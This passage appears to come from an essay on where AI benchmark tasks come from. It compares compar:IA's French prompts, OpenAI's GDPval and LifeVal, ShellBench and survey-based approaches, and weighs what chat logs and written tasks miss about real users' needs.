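compar:IA takes the opposite approach. Visitors tick a box to allow reuse of their data and can start typing. Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site drew more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French among those whose language the team reports. French accounts for about 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, or some 15,000 conversations, so the site has greatly enlarged the supply of French prompts.

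The site records no ages, occupations or other demographics, so it is harder to tell who wrote the prompts. Termignon and colleagues found that science, technology and education account for 32% of the topic labels, and they suspect that schools and universities are overrepresented. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added the site to its course on AI, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026, five times as many people as had visited by February. If they all do, a growing share of the prompts in compar:IA will come from French students in lessons.

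Termignon and colleagues argue that the lack of pay or other rewards makes the prompts more spontaneous. This is plausible for people who visit on their own, but less so for students in workshops, who have to type something. Still, few visitors rely on the site's suggested prompts, which account for less than 6% of queries.

compar:IA publishes its users' prompts, which probably discourages people from entering medical questions and confidential work. Health makes up 3.2% of its topic labels, while it was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in Rutgers University's American panel of ChatGPT users, though the countries and labels differ. compar:IA's privacy filter also removes the whole conversation when it detects personal data, which excludes about 5% of the total. The dataset could therefore include many people who have never used ChatGPT but leave out the questions that matter most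 to them.

Census weights could correct PRISM's mix of people, and partly correct Showdown's, but they can't be used on compar:IA without demographic data. In all three projects, weighting would not correct for people's reluctance to ask certain things.

### Starting from the work people do

Benchmark tasks can also come from sources other than chats. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early example, collected questions from the web to get a realistic mix, then matched each one to a similar question in an existing benchmark that already had an answer key. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's. But the method leaves out requests that have no similar question in an existing benchmark, and it doesn't suit the long jobs that people now give to agents.

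OpenAI began with occupations. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the company explains how it chose the jobs for its benchmark GDPval:

1. It took the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.
2. In each industry, it looked for the five occupations with the largest total pay that consist mostly of knowledge work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, as listed in a government database, involved no physical labour.
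3. It recruited professionals from the resulting 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average.
4. Other experts and a model reviewed the tasks, which left 30 per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI published 220 of them.

GDPval can include the work of a nurse who has never used a chatbot, which a chat log cannot. But its selection rules exclude builders, cooks, unpaid carers, students and anyone in a smaller industry. Its 44 occupations do not include schoolteachers. Each occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so a plain average gives concierges as much weight as registered nurses, although there are far more nurses.

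Some critics would narrow the list of 44 occupations rather than widen it. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of economic output or an official list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. This is a disagreement about the target population. Their list may be better for predicting where AI companies will earn money, but it would be a poor guide to how well models serve the public.

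OpenAI reports in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) that larger gains on GDPval are associated with faster growth in the use of its most capable models, which is some evidence that GDPval measures something businesses care about. But the association concerns companies that already buy from OpenAI, so it can't show whether the tasks fit the work of other companies.

OpenAI extended the approach to life outside work with *LifeVal*, which it announced on 2 November 2026. The tasks include finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. Park's post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), explains how OpenAI chose them. The company started with the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study, which record how people spend their days. It then asked 3,995 people, chosen to represent the population,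 how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each task.

Accounts of LifeVal differ on its size. Park, who worked from the announcement and the data in its charts, counts 169 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, describing OpenAI's 16-page paper in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), reports 148 tasks and a survey of just over 3,800 people. The figures could come from different stages, for instance if some of the 148 tasks have more than one test case and OpenAI discarded some survey responses, but neither Park nor Xinzhiyuan explains the difference.

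According to Xinzhiyuan, the survey matched the US census and measured how much people would pay for help. US consumers would together pay $1.7 trillion a year for a perfect assistant to handle the 148 tasks. Willingness to pay depends on income as well as need, so ranking tasks by total payment favours the problems of richer people. This is a problem for a benchmark with tasks such as completing a Texas application for food assistance, since the people who most need that help can pay least for it. LifeVal's main score partly avoids this problem by giving all 169 tasks equal weight, but it therefore doesn't reflect how much time people spend on each task or how many people face it.

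LifeVal also depends on chat histories more than its origins suggest. Xinzhiyuan reports that the tests connect models to real users' ChatGPT conversations and stored personal details. A model planning dinner might have to find an allergy that the user mentioned months earlier. If so, OpenAI took the topics from surveys of the general population but the personal background from people who have used ChatGPT enough to leave a history. Someone who wants help with childcare but has never used a chatbot would have no such history.

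The public examples are tied to American life. Park lists house-hunting in a Pennsylvania county, concert tickets in Ann Arbor and practice answers for the US law school admission test, and warns that nothing in the announcement supports applying the scores to Korean users or public services. The multinational time-use data widened the search for topics but apparently did not widen the range of places where the tasks are set.

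OpenAI's models have improved rapidly on these tasks, from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 80.0%. Even if the gap between the last two varies across tasks with a standard deviation of only ten percentage points, its standard error on 169 tasks is about 0.8 points, so a gap of 0.6 is no evidence that Astra is better. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, notes that outsiders don't have the full set of tasks, the grading code or the error margins. OpenAI has also used LifeVal for the past year to guide improvements to its models, which may therefore fit the benchmark unusually well. Without the tasks, nobody else can test rival models for comparison.

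Another recent benchmark of everyday tasks has a very different list. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes ShellBench, whose 100 tasks are modelled on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. Typical tasks are reconciling expenses, answering long email threads and sorting files. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, which isn't comparable to its LifeVal score because the two benchmarks grade differently. People who already use agents give them a lot of office work, so a benchmark builder who looked only at their logs could easily overlook a parent searching for a nursery place.

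Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, tried to combine survey data with chat logs. They took the job tasks rated most suitable for ChatGPT in a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, and sorted them into six capabilities, including summarising, reviewing work and finding information. They then checked these categories against data on more than four million Claude prompts, in which the 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of all use.

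This combination widens the sampling frame less than it seems to. A Danish task qualified only if ChatGPT was rated as able to at least halve the time it took. The rating process used GPT-3.5 together with human checks, so tasks that GPT-3.5 seemed unable to help with were excluded before Miller and Tang drew up their categories. The second source describes people who had chosen Claude. The data suit Miller and Tang's purpose, which was to find out whether existing benchmarks cover the common uses of AI, and they identified suitable benchmarks for four of the six capabilities. But unmet needs would have been hard to find in these data.

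### What written tasks lose

People who write benchmark tasks usually include everything a model needs. One LifeVal task, as Xinzhiyuan reproduces it, asks for a flight from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March with at most one stop, paid for with the credit card points in the user's account. A real traveller might leave out the date or forget to mention the points until the model suggests paying cash. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in GDPval, where each task comes with clear instructions and reference files. A lawyer may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document.

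The paper *GDPval* (2025) reports that models did better when they received more context. Xinzhiyuan reports that results on LifeVal fell steeply when researchers deleted the extra background from the tasks. A model will therefore probably do better on carefully written tasks than on people's own first messages. The ranking of models could also change if some cope better than others with missing information, for instance by asking a sensible question. A single-attempt test such as GDPval can't measure that, because nobody can answer the model's question as a chatbot user would.

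Surveys have a different weakness, since they record what people say they want, and even regular chatbot users misjudge their own habits. Time-use surveys reduce this problem because respondents report what they did, but time spent is a poor measure of the need for help. Someone may enjoy cooking for an hour a day but give up on a benefits form after ten minutes.

A survey could recover some of the lost wording by asking respondents to type the message they would send, with whatever details they have on hand. The messages would still be hypothetical, but they would keep the respondents' own language and omissions, which professional task writers tend to correct.

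### The case for one provider's logs

Chat logs already contain the wording of users' prompts. They also come from people who wanted an answer. A user who pastes in a tenancy agreement the night before signing it has much more at stake than a paid participant inventing a question. The user knows which clause worries them and will notice if the model ignores it. Their follow-up messages can show where the first answer fell short.

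Logs are also far larger than any recruited sample. PRISM's 8,011 conversations would contain about eight examples of a request that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and would have only an 8% chance of containing one that occurs once in 100,000. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) breaks down ChatGPT use into 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. If PRISM's conversations were spread evenly, there would be about one for every two combinations of country and activity. A small recruited sample can include the right proportion of older people or Urdu speakers but still have too few of their prompts to rank models separately for them.

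The case against adding outside prompts is strongest when a provider tests models for its own customers. Those customers are the target population, and their requests depend on the product's tools and files in ways that a general survey wouldn't capture, as with K-Dense's scientists. OpenAI also got better forecasts from its own recent traffic than from WildChat. Adding prompts from a census-matched sample could make such a benchmark worse, because some people in the sample will never use the product.

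A provider's own logs are less useful for learning why people leave or what would persuade others to join. The logs may include a former customer's last conversation, but not the requests they took elsewhere. To find out more, the provider would have to recruit former customers and people who never signed up, and ask what they are trying to get done.
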